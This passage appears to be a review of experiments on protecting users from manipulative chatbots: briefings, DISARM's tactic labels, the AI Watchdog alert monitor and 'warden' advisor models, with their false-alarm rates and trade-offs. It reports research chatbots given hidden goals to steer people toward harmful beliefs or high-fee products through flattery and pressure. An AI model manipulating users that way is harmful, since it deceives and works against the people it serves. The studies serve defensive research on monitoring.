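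The experiment on AI Watchdog includes a small test of related methods. Before talking with a manipulative chatbot, 30 people read a briefing on five kinds of manipulation, and another 30 read the briefing and wrote a manipulative message of their own. The first group followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 60.0% of the time and the second 59.3%, compared with 71.7% for people who had no preparation. Neither group's difference from the unprepared group was statistically significant, and adding the writing exercise made almost no difference. The result gives no support to the general idea that active practice works better than instruction, but it does not refute Komissarov, since writing a manipulative message is not the same as falling for one.

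### Labels that appear during the conversation

Users may not think of a warning they read last month when a chatbot starts to flatter them, so several teams have built tools that point out manipulation as it happens. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect so far. In the study, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on an everyday topic, such as managing money, in one session of seven to ten messages. The chatbot had hidden instructions to push each person towards a harmful belief, for example by encouraging risky investments.

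About half the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and labelled the earlier replies that had used a manipulative tactic. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed how it might influence the reader and what hidden goal it might serve. People with DISARM moved 3.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for people without it.

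These participants had already read three replies before the notice appeared, so learning about manipulation partway through a conversation can evidently still help. But some of the difference may come from what participants thought the researchers wanted. They had just read that the chatbot was manipulative, and reporting a large change of mind would have meant admitting that the manipulation had worked.

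The labels were also better than any a company could offer today. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and hidden goal to use, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. An independent tool would have to identify tactics from the text alone. When Smith and colleagues tried this, two of them labeled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model's labels agreed with theirs hardly more often than chance.

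Nobody in the experiment talked with an honest chatbot, so blanket distrust could explain the result. People with DISARM rated the chatbot lower on all ten measures, including how capable it was. That was a fair reaction to this chatbot, but they might have reacted the same way to an honest one. After the researchers revealed the manipulation to everyone, belief that AI assistants in general have users' interests at heart fell further among people who had used DISARM, which hints at wider distrust.

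Most people did not actively challenge the chatbot when they saw the tags. Participants with DISARM did not resist in about 40% of their messages, disputed the chatbot's claims or reasoning in 28%, and questioned its motives in fewer than 5%. Those who resisted less tended to move further towards the harmful belief, but this may be because people who were harder to persuade argued more. Smith and colleagues also worry that such an interface could make people feel safe continuing to talk to a chatbot they would do better to leave.

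### When to alert the user, and how often alerts are wrong

AI Watchdog uses a separate language model to read each exchange, so it does not need access to the chatbot's plans. When the model detects one of five kinds of manipulation, including flattery, favouring a brand and claiming human experiences, an animated dog beside the chat barks. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it in a single session with 150 Americans, who planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation about social media. The researchers instructed the chatbot to include manipulation in ten of its 28 replies, each followed by a choice.

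| Protection (30 people in each group) | Manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert that people had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible alert had a statistically significant effect. For example, half of the unprotected group chose a hotel that was more expensive and worse rated than the alternative, compared with 13% of people who saw these alerts. This does not show that dismissible alerts work better than the other methods, because the protected groups did not differ significantly from one another. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed real differences.

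The alerts changed people's choices but did not make them more likely to report manipulation. Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Those who saw alerts may have thought it pointless to flag something the dog had already caught. Or the alert may have made them pause and compare the two hotels without deciding whether the chatbot was manipulative.

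In the group with dismissible alerts, nearly a third of the system's alerts were false. Per person, it caught about 8.7 of the ten planned manipulations and raised about 4.1 alerts on the other 18 replies. An alert counted as false if the experimenters had planned no manipulation for that reply, but human coders found that the chatbot had mostly followed the plan.

In ordinary use, the proportion of false alerts could be much higher. If one reply in a hundred were manipulative and the system made errors at the same rates, it would raise about one correct alert and 22 false ones per hundred replies. A user would soon have good reason to ignore the alerts. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report how often people followed the manipulative recommendations but not how often they followed the ordinary ones, so the experiment doesn't show how false alerts affected people's use of good advice.

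### A second model that advises the user

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the standard set out above because it includes an honest chatbot as well as a manipulative one. In the experiment, 120 people made four decisions in one session, each after talking with a chatbot. They chose between two job candidates, between two business plans and among three investment funds, and decided how much of their computer a coding assistant could access. In two tasks, chosen at random, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest fee. In the other two, it gave honest help.

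Some participants also had a "warden", a second language model that read the conversation and could send them private advice. It could not block the chatbot's messages or see its hidden reasoning. Manipulative chatbots steered participants to the intended decision 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The effect was large in three of the tasks, but the 19-point drop in the hiring task was not statistically significant.

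The warden also made honest chatbots less useful. After honest advice, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. Each group had only about 120 honest conversations, so the true drop could be anywhere from close to zero to twice as large.

Honest advice is hard to distinguish from manipulation because an adviser may have good reasons for trying to change a user's mind. The warden sometimes treated discussion of a candidate's weaknesses as steering, and in the investment task it warned people about honest chatbots that recommended the fund with the best expected return. Some false alarms were harmless. When the coding assistant asked for access to a folder it needed, warned users often offered to upload individual files instead, which would also have worked.

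A warden's value depends on how common manipulation is. If all wrong decisions are equally harmful, a 35-point gain in manipulative conversations outweighs an 8.6-point loss in honest ones only when more than about one conversation in five is manipulative. Few people are likely to encounter manipulation that often. A warden could still be worthwhile where one bad decision could do serious harm, such as giving a stranger's program access to every file on a computer.

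Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which language models played the users. Wardens reduced the success rate of manipulative chatbots from 34.7% to 12.3%, and even the weakest wardens, which were no more capable than the simulated users they advised, reduced it to 13.5%. But wardens also reduced the success rate of honest chatbots by 14.8 percentage points, so by the same calculation, manipulation would have to occur in about two conversations in five for the benefit to outweigh this loss. The simulated users followed the warden's warnings much more closely than people did, so these figures are more useful for comparing wardens than for predicting human behaviour.

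Another simulation suggests that a warden can help by explaining its warnings. Manipulative chatbots succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden did this than when it could send only a general notice of risk. With real users, its explanations often included a reason to reject the chatbot's advice. For example, it told one person that a website project did not need access to their whole home directory. Like the checking button tested by Liao and Sundar, such explanations can help even when people are persuaded by a chatbot's arguments rather than because they fail to notice its motives.

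A warden has drawbacks besides false alarms. A second model has to read every message, which takes computing time and gives another company access to private conversations unless the model runs on the user's own device. AI Watchdog uses an openly available model partly so that it may eventually run on users' devices, but in the experiment it ran on the researchers' server. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also point out that someone with other motives could use the same kind of alert to manipulate people, and they call for independent audits of both the monitor and the chatbot.

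### Whether protection lasts

Someone who has used a warden for months might learn to recognise manipulation without it, come to depend on it, or stop reading its messages. The inoculation experiments followed people for weeks or months after treatment, but tested them on misinformation rather than conversations with chatbots. The experiments on the political warning, DISARM, AI Watchdog and wardens each lasted one session, and none tested people with a new manipulative chatbot after removing the protection.

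To find out whether having a warden teaches people something lasting or makes them dependent on it, researchers could compare people who have had one for two months, people who have just lost theirs after two months, and people who never had one. Everyone would talk with an unfamiliar chatbot that gave some accurate and some misleading advice. If the people who had lost their warden judged the advice better than those who never had one, they would have learned something that lasted, and if they judged it worse, they would have become dependent. Researchers would also need to avoid telling people after each choice whether the advice was right, because that feedback could teach all three groups.

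There is reason to expect that people will start to ignore alerts. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that, in computer security research, repeated warnings lose their effect, and changing their appearance slows the decline. In their own study, participants who could dismiss the alerts would have seen about 13 in a single session. Smith and colleagues tried to limit the problem by making only DISARM's first notice compulsory, after people in an early trial found repeated warnings burdensome and rarely used a permanent panel of details. It is not known whether people would keep reading the optional tags for months.

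Users could come to depend even on a tool that works well. In the AI Watchdog experiment, 36% of all replies were meant to be manipulative, but only about 8% of those that drew no alert were, so a user would be right to find the lack of an alert reassuring. After several months, she might no longer look for manipulation herself, and she might still take the lack of an alert as a good sign when using a different app that doesn't have the tool.
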